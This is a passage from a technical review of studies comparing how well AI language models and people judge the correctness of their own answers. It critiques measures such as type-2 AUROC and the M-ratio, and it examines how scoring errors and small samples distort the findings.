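| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 runs | 68% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
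| Pictionary | People | 164 | 62% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 30 runs | 63% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 runs | 5% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Trivia | People | 110 | 52% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 100 runs | 63% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 runs | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 runs | 73% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 runs | 60% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
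| University | People | 110 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 100 runs | 54% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 runs | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 runs | 64% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 runs | 47% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The two AUROC columns lead to different verdicts. On the pooled scores, models beat people in six of the 14 comparisons, tied in eight and never lost. On the averages, they won four, tied six and lost four: ChatGPT-4 on Pictionary, and ChatGPT-4o and both Claude models on the university questions. (One of the pooled wins and one of the losses were only marginally significant.)

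Pooling puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose one person rates right answers 60% and wrong ones 50%, while another rates right answers 100% and wrong ones 90%. Each has a perfect AUROC of 1. If both get half their answers right, their pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the second person's errors get higher ratings than the first person's right answers. Runs of a single model mostly share rating habits, so pooling usually lowers a model's AUROC less.

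The averages may have a different flaw, because pROC, the software package Cash and colleagues used, can inflate scores. By default, it finds which group of answers, right or wrong, has the higher median rating, and treats high ratings as a sign that an answer belongs to that group. If the researchers left that setting on, many scores below 0.5 would have flipped to above 0.5. Random ratings on 15 football games would then average roughly 0.62, which is what people and both chatbots scored. Flipping would also explain why Haiku's trivia score rises from 0.48 to 0.57 when the runs are scored separately. The averages are more trustworthy on Pictionary, where scores were well above chance.

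In the review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) give football as an example of models having higher sensitivity than people, though they warn about small samples. The football evidence is weak even for that cautious claim, because Bard's pooled lead was not quite significant (p = 0.09) and disappeared in the averages.

### More accurate and more sensitive

On the trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, got an average of 16.2 out of 22 right, compared with 11.5 for people. It was also better at telling which answers were right, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for people.

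This still doesn't show that Sonnet was more *efficient*. People got barely more than the 11 right answers that guessing would produce. They had almost no knowledge to base their confidence on, so even excellent insight would have given them an AUROC of only about 0.52.

Cash and colleagues note that the AUROC partly depends on task performance, but they don't correct for it. The signal detection model gives a rough correction for the two-choice tasks. The next table compares each model's pooled AUROC with that of an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy. These estimates are not from the paper. They leave out people, Gemini on trivia, and Haiku on the university questions, because accuracy near or below 50% gives no usable d'.

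| Task | Model | Accuracy | Ideal observer's AUROC | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| University | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Sonnet 3.5 came fairly close to the ideal on trivia, so its lead over people there seems to come from both knowing more and using that knowledge reasonably well.

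### More accurate but no more sensitive

On the university questions, Sonnet 3.7 was the most accurate by a wide margin, but its confidence ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.52, while an ideal observer with the same accuracy would have scored about 0.62. Gemini 2.0 Flash got fewer of the same questions right, but its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than Sonnet's did. Gemini's AUROC was slightly above the ideal observer's, perhaps because the questions covered three topics that differed in difficulty.

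Sonnet 3.7 also had the same pooled AUROC as people, despite its higher accuracy. People's efficiency can't be estimated here, so we can't conclude that Sonnet 3.7 was less efficient. People got 51.5% right, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.08. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', and dividing by such a small number makes it meaningless, because an error of 0.04 in meta-d' would change it by 0.5.

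Sonnet's shortfall is also uncertain. Its total number of right answers varied little from run to run. By the calculation used earlier for GPT-4's errors about Japan, this implies that if Sonnet missed a question in one run, it typically missed that question in nearly 90% of them. The 100 runs are therefore in effect one test-taker answering 30 questions, and the standard error of such a test-taker's AUROC is about 0.1, as large as the shortfall. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that their runs are not fully independent.

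Two chatbots also differed in how they compared with people at predicting the Oscars. ChatGPT-3.5 picked more winners than people did and had a much higher pooled AUROC (0.75 against 0.58). Gemini 1.0 Ultra picked even more winners, 6.1 of nine against people's 3.7, but its pooled AUROC was the same as theirs. Higher accuracy normally makes it easier to get a high AUROC, so Gemini's efficiency may have been lower than people's. However, the same calculation suggests that Gemini missed mostly the same three categories every time, so its AUROC depends heavily on how it happened to rate those three predictions.

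### Equal accuracy on Pictionary

The Pictionary comparison is the best matched of the five, with items, performance and difficulty all roughly equal without any adjustment by the researchers. On average, ChatGPT-4 named 12.5 of the 20 sketches correctly and people named 12.4, so neither had an advantage from better performance. The same words also tended to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.87 between people's accuracy and ChatGPT's across the 20 words.

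People were slightly better than the model at judging their own guesses. The difference was not significant in the pooled scores (0.79 against 0.76, p = 0.14), but it was in the averages (0.83 against 0.77, p = 0.01). It is in the same direction as the GPT-4 result, though much smaller than the gap on four-choice questions about Japan. The comparison also covered only one model and 20 words, and people had only 15 seconds per sketch.

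Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on the same task are a strong example of how far calibration and sensitivity can diverge. It named 0.9 of 20 sketches correctly on average, but afterwards estimated that it had named 14.4. Its confidence was far too high overall, yet still tended to be higher for the few sketches it got right, and its pooled AUROC of 0.74 was not significantly below people's. That AUROC is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600, and 11 of the 30 runs had none, so it is weak evidence that Gemini was as sensitive as people.

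### Were the same questions hard for people and models?

The match in difficulty between people and models on Pictionary was not typical. On trivia, people's accuracy on each question was almost unrelated to any model's (correlations of 0.05 to 0.21), so people and models faced different mixes of easy and hard questions even though the questions were the same. The models' accuracies were more closely related to one another, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.82 in five of the six pairs. On the university questions, the correlations between people and models were higher, at 0.50 to 0.71.

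Confidence followed a similar pattern. People's average confidence on each item correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.88 on Pictionary, and with the four models' at 0.46 to 0.71 on the university questions. On trivia, only the correlation with Sonnet (0.46) was significant.

Cash and colleagues also correlated people's overconfidence on each item with ChatGPT's, and found a correlation of 0.91 on Pictionary. They take such correlations as a sign of some metacognitive similarity. But part of the correlation follows from how overconfidence is calculated. It is confidence minus accuracy, and people and ChatGPT already matched closely on both. A bad sketch of an owl could make people and a chatbot fail in the same way even if they arrive at their confidence ratings in entirely different ways.

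### Estimating the score before and after the task

In the last three studies, participants did a short practice round, predicted how many answers they would get right in the main round, and estimated their score after finishing it. If they learned something about their own performance from doing the task, the estimate should be closer to their actual score than the prediction was.

| Task | Who | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actual |
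|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictionary (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
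| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 14.1 |

ChatGPT and Gemini were too optimistic before each task, and their average estimates rose further afterwards. Gemini raised its estimate from 10 to 14 after recognising almost none of the sketches. Haiku was the exception, as its estimates became more accurate after both tasks.

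Cash and colleagues conclude that most of the models failed to learn from experience as people did. But a general tendency to revise estimates up or down could explain much of the change in the averages without any learning, for people as well as for models. Sonnet's estimate rose after both tasks, which made it more accurate on trivia, where it had been too low, and less accurate on the university questions, where it had been about right. People's estimates fell after all three tasks. This made them more accurate where people had been overconfident, but on trivia it took them from about right to below what guessing would give. The typical size of an individual's error fell significantly only on Pictionary, from 2.95 sketches to 2.36.

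### The coaching exam

In a smaller study, *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues, 2024), AI models outperformed people "across all metacognitive metrics", according to the abstract. The study gave five models and two people 20 questions modelled on a professional coaching exam that both people had recently passed. For each situation, participants chose the best and the worst of four possible responses by the coach, and rated their confidence in each choice.

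The results don't support that for the "best" choices. The study measured sensitivity as the rate of high confidence in right answers minus the rate in wrong answers. Both groups got all of the "best" choices right, so their scores, 1.00 for people and 0.98 for the models, only show how often they were highly confident. People had no average bias, while the models were slightly underconfident.

The models were right on 40% of the "worst" choices and people on 30%. But sensitivity was close to zero for both groups, at 0.03 for the models and −0.04 for people. GPT-4 was the only model with sensitivity above zero, and it had helped write the questions. The models had a clearer advantage in overconfidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.74 for people. That comparison also has a problem, because a gap of 0.74 at 30% accuracy would put people's average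 confidence at 104%.

Pavlović and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say the sample was too small for statistical tests. The study included only two people, so it can't establish whether models are generally more sensitive or more efficient than humans.

### Much better calibration, similar sensitivity

In a much larger study, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern for overconfidence. They generated 10,000 yes/no reasoning questions from facts in an online database, so that models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Online participants each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

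People got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%, while GPT-4o got 63% right with an average confidence of 94%, so people were far better calibrated. People and models also tended to be unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence ratings.

Sun and colleagues measured how steeply accuracy rose with confidence. A 10-point rise in confidence went with a rise in accuracy of about 5 points for people and about 26 points for GPT-4o. The researchers treat the steeper slope as a weakness because GPT-4o's accuracy falls faster than its confidence, so its overconfidence gets worse as it becomes less sure.

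A steep slope doesn't reduce sensitivity, however. It means that small differences between GPT-4o's ratings go with large differences in accuracy. As with the questions about Japan, sensitivity also depends on how much the ratings vary. GPT-4o's ratings varied little, and the correlation between its confidence and correctness was about 0.26. Sun and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for people. But if people's ratings ran from 50% to 100% and averaged 70%, a slope of 0.5 allows a correlation of about 0.26 at most, and only if every rating was either 50% or 100%. The true figure is probably lower. So although people were much better calibrated than GPT-4o, they don't seem to have been more sensitive, but pooling ratings from many people again puts them at a disadvantage.

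### Newer models

The newest model Cash and colleagues tested dates from early 2025. They saw little sign that newer generations had better metacognition, but their tasks changed along with the models, so their studies can't separate progress over time from differences between tasks. The comparisons covered here that use models from late 2025 and 2026 don't provide the measurements needed to compare metacognitive efficiency.

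ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 four-choice questions. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%, but their Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.103 and 0.105.

When accuracies differ, equal Brier scores can reflect different gains from confidence ratings. An agent that always states its average accuracy, p, as its confidence has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's actual ratings reduced this score by half, while Gemini's reduced it by 28%. The more accurate agent therefore gained less from its confidence ratings, which is at least consistent with a dissociation between accuracy and metacognitive efficiency.

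The Brier score doesn't measure metacognitive efficiency, because it mixes calibration with sensitivity. A quarter of the questions were also deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The volunteer got 28% of these right, close to chance. High-performing models tended to report 25% confidence on them, which is right for a pure guess, but their answers were correct far more often than that. Gemini's gain may be smaller partly because it guessed better than its reported confidence implied. With only one volunteer, we can't tell how typical the human score is.

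*SciPredict* (2026) found a contrast more like the one with GPT-4. It asked models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. The experts were right more often when they were more confident, but the models' confidence differed little between right and wrong predictions.

The most recent comparison has the best type-1 data. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 19 models judge whether portraits were real photographs or AI-generated, and compared them with 1,667 adults who had judged images from the same set. Claude Fable 5 reached a d' of 3.41 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.13, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties.

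The full title adds that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", by which it means the balance between answering "real" and "AI". Fable 5 was so inclined to answer "AI" that it misjudged 23% of the real photographs. Its accuracy, weighted to match the mix of images people saw, was 88.6%, about the same as that of people in their twenties, despite its much higher d'. The two leading models were fairly well calibrated in the sense that their confidence matched their accuracy, and Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

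Fable 5 and Sol were about 9 points more confident when right than when wrong. For most of the models tested a month earlier, the difference was within 2 points of zero. Kim and colleagues see this as improving metacognition, but a higher d' would widen the difference even if the models used their evidence no better. The study doesn't measure human efficiency, because people rated their confidence only once, in a survey after the task. Those ratings show that more accurate people tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.38), but not whether each person could tell their own right answers from their errors.

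Liu and colleagues describe a study of another kind of self-judgement, in which people and AI models reported how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 could do this about as well as people, but GPT-4o could not.

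## Does the gap between AI models survive better measurement?

Most comparisons between people and AI leave efficiency uncertain because they use few questions and don't correct for accuracy. Comparing AI models with one another is easier, because researchers can give each model thousands of questions and choose tasks that suit the M-ratio. One such study found a clear case of a more accurate model that was worse at judging its own answers. Another seemed to show that this pattern was general, but it largely disappeared once the author fixed a scoring error.

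### The most accurate model with the lowest M-ratio

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, on three two-choice tasks:

- **Sentiment:** Decide whether a sentence or fragment is positive or negative.
- **Speech or writing:** Decide whether a sentence comes from speech or from a written text.
- **Missing word:** Decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence.

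The models saw one sentence per conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. They judged 10,000 sentences in each task except sentiment, where they judged 20,000 because they made so few errors.

| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
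| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek was the best of the three at telling speech from writing, but it had the lowest M-ratio. Its ratings were also the least useful in absolute terms, with an AUROC of 0.63 against GPT-5's 0.73.

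With this many trials, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore treated differences in M-ratio of less than about 5% as negligible, and called a difference conclusive only if its whole 95% interval lay beyond that limit. GPT-5's lead of 0.21 over DeepSeek on speech or writing passed this test. Mistral's lead of 0.12 over DeepSeek and GPT-5's lead of 0.09 over Mistral did not, although both were statistically significant.

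The dissociation between DeepSeek and GPT-5 is therefore well supported on this task, though their difference in d' was modest. With no response bias, their d' values would correspond to about 90% correct for DeepSeek and 88% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's M-ratio was also conclusively lower than the other models' on sentiment, where all three had almost the same d', so its low M-ratio on speech or writing is unlikely to be a side effect of correcting for performance.

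The difference may not come from the models themselves. GPT-5 ran at its default "medium" reasoning setting, while DeepSeek ran in a mode without reasoning. Servajean and Servajean note that the amount of reasoning, the confidence scale, or asking for the rating in a separate prompt could affect the results.

All three models usually became more cautious when the prompt said that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They moved the criterion so that they needed stronger evidence to give that answer. On the speech-or-writing task, switching the risk from one answer to the other moved GPT-5's criterion by 2.2 standard deviations, DeepSeek's by 0.7 and Mistral's by 0.4. DeepSeek was the most accurate model on this task but adjusted much less than GPT-5. A larger shift isn't necessarily better, because the right amount depends on how serious the error would be.

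### When the AUROC and the M-ratio disagree

Within each task, the models ranked mostly the same by AUROC as by M-ratio. The two measures differed more for a single model across tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, but its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 and rose with its d'. Across all nine model-task combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and d' was 0.9.

One pair of results even ranked in opposite orders:

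| | d' | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral on speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Mistral used more of the evidence it had (a higher M-ratio), but DeepSeek's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. Both differences are statistically significant, although the published intervals suggest that the difference in M-ratio would be inconclusive under the researchers' 5% rule.

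Servajean and Servajean attribute Mistral's lower AUROC to its lower d', but that seems to explain only part of the difference. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d' of 1.77 would have an AUROC of about 0.77, well above Mistral's 0.67. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 0.83, close to its actual 0.80. Outside the sentiment task, the models didn't use the full confidence scale, and Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. The resulting ties in confidence would lower its AUROC without necessarily lowering its M-ratio.

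### How well do the measures work?

Rahnev's assessment of 17 measures of metacognition shows how far each can be trusted, at least in people. It used six experiments in which a total of more than 1,000 participants made two-choice judgements about what they saw.

Rahnev first checked whether each measure would fall when confidence ratings got worse. In a small share of trials, he lowered confidence by one point for right answers and raised it by one point for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one experiment, changing 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98.

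A good measure of efficiency should also stay the same when the task gets easier or when someone simply gives higher confidence ratings. The table shows how much five of the measures changed, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when ratings shift upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
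| meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| M-ratio (meta-d' / d') | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| AUROC divided by the ideal observer's AUROC | −0.39 | +0.09 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |

The uncorrected measures depend heavily on performance. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrects, making people look less efficient on easier tasks. Liu and colleagues list this difference alongside the M-ratio as a measure of efficiency for language models, but Rahnev advises against using it to correct for performance.

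The M-ratio also overcorrects slightly, which could make a more accurate agent look a little less efficient than it is, but the effect is probably too small to explain DeepSeek's result. It rises slightly when ratings shift upwards, which could make overconfident models look more efficient than they are. Response bias had no clear effect on any of the 17 measures, but only ten people took part in that test.

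Reliability depends on which scores are compared. With at least 100 trials, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlated above 0.83 for every measure. People's scores on different days agreed much less. Even with 400 trials a day, the M-ratio's reliability across days was only 0.42, compared with 0.84 for d'. A person's M-ratio on one day therefore poorly predicts their M-ratio on another, although this result comes from a single experiment with 70 people.

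Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, because none of the other measures was clearly better overall. He advises using tasks with a d' above 1, where the ratio is more stable, and checking the result with a second measure. He also warns that an M-ratio below 1 doesn't always mean that information was lost between the answer and the rating.

### Why the M-ratio fails on open-ended questions

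Rahnev's recommendation applies only to two-choice tasks. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, shows what can go wrong with open-ended questions. It tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

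The first version of the paper reported M-ratios. Open-ended answers don't fall into two categories like "left" and "right", so that version treated correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence as the response. This meant d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio tends to be close to 1 whatever the model's efficiency.

The TriviaQA scores show the problem. Both they and the information scores that Cacioli later used instead predate a correction to the scoring.

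| Model | Accuracy | "d'" | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC | Normalised metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 60% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-Base | 43% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 43% | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The most accurate model should score highest on a measure of type-1 performance, but it scores lowest on this "d'". The models rank in the same order on this "d'" as on the AUROC because both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

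The M-ratios that differ from 1 mostly reflect the shape of the confidence distributions. They had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of whether confidence varied more among wrong answers or right ones. The M-ratio and normalised metacognitive information could also give opposite results on the same data. Geography was the subject in which Gemma-2 judged its answers best by M-ratio (1.51) but worst by normalised metacognitive information (0.065).

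*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) seemed to show that M-ratios on open-ended questions depend on how the model is stored. Cacioli tested two versions of Llama-3-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions, one stored with 16-bit numbers and one compressed to use fewer bits. The M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four topics in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the 16-bit version (1.54). The order of the topics by AUROC was the same in both versions. Cacioli concluded that compression changes the M-ratio by shifting d' more in some topics than in others.

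However, the M-ratio may have been unstable. Every d' was below 0.9, and the M-ratio also varied a lot between question sets in the same format. In the compressed format, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects on one set of trivia questions (0.79) and the highest on another (1.35).

### The scoring error

In the second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, dated 15 July 2026, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with normalised metacognitive information. The new measure reversed the main result. On TriviaQA, it ranked the models in exactly the opposite order to accuracy, with a rank correlation of −1.00. The paper reported the same pattern on Natural Questions. More accurate models seemed to have less informative confidence.

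A third version followed at the end of July. The scoring program had marked many long correct answers as wrong, which understated one model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. The most and least accurate models on TriviaQA had been only 17.3 points apart. After the scoring was corrected, the rank correlation was −0.80 on one question set and 0.00 on the other.

Such an error can happen because the program accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one or were at least 85% similar to it. If similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts, "It is Lake Biwa" is only 75% similar to "Lake Biwa" and would count as wrong.

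This kind of error obviously lowers measured accuracy. It also changes how informative confidence appears, because some of the "wrong" answers are really right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a type-2 AUROC of 0.80, with bell-shaped spreads of confidence. If the scorer marks 12 of the right answers as wrong, the result depends on which 12:

| Right answers marked as wrong | Measured accuracy | Measured type-2 AUROC |
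|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.80 |
| 12 at random | 48% | 0.73 |
| The 12 with the lowest confidence | 48% | 0.92 |
| The 12 with the highest confidence | 48% | 0.58 |

Even random scoring errors can create a false dissociation, because they affect accurate models more. Suppose two models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and the scorer wrongly rejects 5% of each model's right answers. If a model is 50% accurate, only about 5% of its answers marked wrong are really right, and its measured AUROC is 0.79. If a model is 90% accurate, 31% of its answers marked wrong are really right, and its measured AUROC falls to 0.71. The more accurate model's confidence therefore appears less informative than the other's.

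The effect of scoring errors linked to confidence is harder to predict, since they can push the AUROC either way. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed that this problem affects common evaluation methods by comparing seven ways of scoring answers across four models and four sets of questions. Many automatic scorers were biased towards short answers, and some measures of confidence also tended to be higher for short answers, so those measures were credited for predicting the scorer's mistakes. Answer length alone, used as a measure of confidence, did well with scorers that compare wording or text similarity but came last when another language model judged the answers.

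The language-model judges' ratings also matched human ratings most closely on the 450 answers that people checked. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend them, but advise checking any judge against human ratings first. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of confidence, because its mistakes in the two roles may be related.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most, but not all, of this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a scorer may mark a response wrong because it can't tell which option the response chose. If that happens more often with long responses, length can distort the results again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned as the answer. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong,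 the scorer could record one of those instead. On one test, this created a false difference of 29.8 percentage points between two models.

### Why four models are too few

Even with perfect scoring, Cacioli's four models would have been too few to establish that accuracy and informative confidence are inversely related. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect inverse ranking would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A rank correlation of −0.80 or lower would happen by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 orders produce it (the perfect inverse and the three made by swapping two neighbouring models in it).

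The second set of questions adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same four models answered it. Two of those models are also closely related, since Llama-3-Instruct is Llama-3-Base with further training.

Even if the inverse correlation is real, accurate models may not be worse at monitoring themselves. Cacioli suggested a simpler explanation in the second version. A weak model makes many obvious errors with low confidence, which are easy to separate from its right answers. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its remaining errors are more often plausible-looking near misses. Normalised metacognitive information doesn't correct for this difference.

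Some findings survived the corrected scoring. Gemma-2's confidence was still the least informative, and how informative a model's confidence was still depended on the subject. The temperature effect described earlier also remained. Having only four models matters less for the subject and temperature findings, because those comparisons are made within each model and draw on thousands of answers.

### Does the "decoupling" method work?

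In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues present a method that they say separates a model's metacognitive ability from its ability to answer questions. They turn each multiple-choice question into several two-choice questions by pairing the right option with each wrong one, in both orders. They then group the model's confidence into a few levels and calculate a score. Servajean and Servajean note that this score is very close to the M-ratio, although the fitting procedure is different. The method avoids the problem with Cacioli's first version because it uses two-choice questions and takes d' from the answers.

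To test the method, Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 on eight sets of questions, on subjects including maths, medicine and business ethics. They reasoned that a measure unaffected by task difficulty should vary little between sets. The standard deviation divided by the mean was less than 0.01 for their method, compared with 0.29 to 0.73 for the AUROC, depending on how they obtained the model's confidence.

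Low variation isn't enough to show that the method works, because a formula that always gave 0.5 would vary even less. A better test would also check whether the score falls when only the confidence ratings get worse, as in Rahnev's experiment with altered ratings. Wang and colleagues' score does change with how they obtained the confidence. It averaged 0.32 when GPT-3.5 stated its confidence, 0.53 when it first listed several possible answers, and 0.60 when they measured how often repeated answers agreed. But these comparisons don't show that the score separates metacognition from accuracy.

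The scores are also suspiciously stable. With simple stated confidence, they ranged only from 0.319 to 0.328 across the eight sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios had a standard error of about 0.03 with 10,000 trials on the speech-or-writing task. A standard error of 0.003 would require around a million questions per set, far more than these sets contain. Even if GPT-3.5 were equally efficient in every subject, random error alone should have made the scores vary more.

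The AUROC figures are also puzzling. If every AUROC were between 0.5 and 1, their variation could not be much above 0.35. The reported variation is 0.73, so either some scores were well below chance or the calculation differed from the usual one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

Wang and colleagues also report that more capable models have better metacognition, the opposite of the pattern in Cacioli's second version. Average scores were 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for LLaMA2, an older model from Meta. The order was the same for all three methods they compared for obtaining confidence. But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the result relies on scores whose stability remains unexplained.

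## When is a less accurate agent with better confidence more useful?

A less accurate agent can be the better choice if its user acts on its confidence, for example by discarding its least confident answers or getting a second opinion on them. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on what else the user can do with questions the agent answers with low confidence.

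### Keeping only the confident answers

The simplest use of confidence is abstention, withholding any answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reports results for small models that keep only the more confident half of their trivia answers. These figures come from the version with corrected scoring, and confidence is again the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

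| Model | Type-2 AUROC | Correct, all answers | Correct, more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 0.76 | 62.7% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.83 | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.85 | 47.8% | 74.0% |

Llama-3-Instruct is 4.3 points behind Gemma-2 without abstention but 2.7 points ahead with it. Llama-3-Base gains the most from abstention, but it was so far behind without it that it still trails Gemma-2 by 6.1 points.

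Abstention also withholds some right answers, so whether it helps depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses c points, and a withheld one scores zero. Over 100 questions, Gemma-2 scores 62.7 − 37.3c if it answers everything, and Llama-3-Instruct scores 41.4 − 8.6c if it answers only the 50 it is most confident about. Llama-3-Instruct scores higher once c exceeds about 0.74. Below that, the user does better with all the answers from Gemma-2, the more accurate model.

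The 2.7-point lead is uncertain because the grading program makes mistakes. Cacioli had people check a further 630 answers from seven models, and 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program still marked wrong were right. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The program marks about 20% of Gemma-2's confident answers wrong. If 18.4% of those are right, Gemma-2's score is 3.7 points too low, which is more than the gap between the two models.

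These figures also assume that something outside the model applies the cut-off. A model that decides for itself when to abstain may not use the information it has. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that some models gave more informative ratings of a task before attempting it when they reflected on the effort it would take than when they reflected only on their confidence. But the more informative ratings didn't lead to better decisions about when to abstain.

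### Combining a person's answer with an AI's

Instead of discarding a doubtful answer, a user can fall back on their own. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how accurate the final decisions would be, under these assumptions:

- The person and the AI each answer the question, and the person then chooses one of the two answers.
- The person is equally likely to be right on every question, and knows how likely that is.
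- The AI's confidence, converted to log-odds, follows one bell curve when it is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong.
- The person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence.

The formula also treats the person's errors as unrelated to the AI's. In that case, the best policy is to follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than the person's.

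Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. Let s be the distance between the AI's two confidence curves in standard deviations. (Li and Steyvers call it d, but it isn't the d' of the type-1 task.) The type-2 AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The accuracy of the final decisions is

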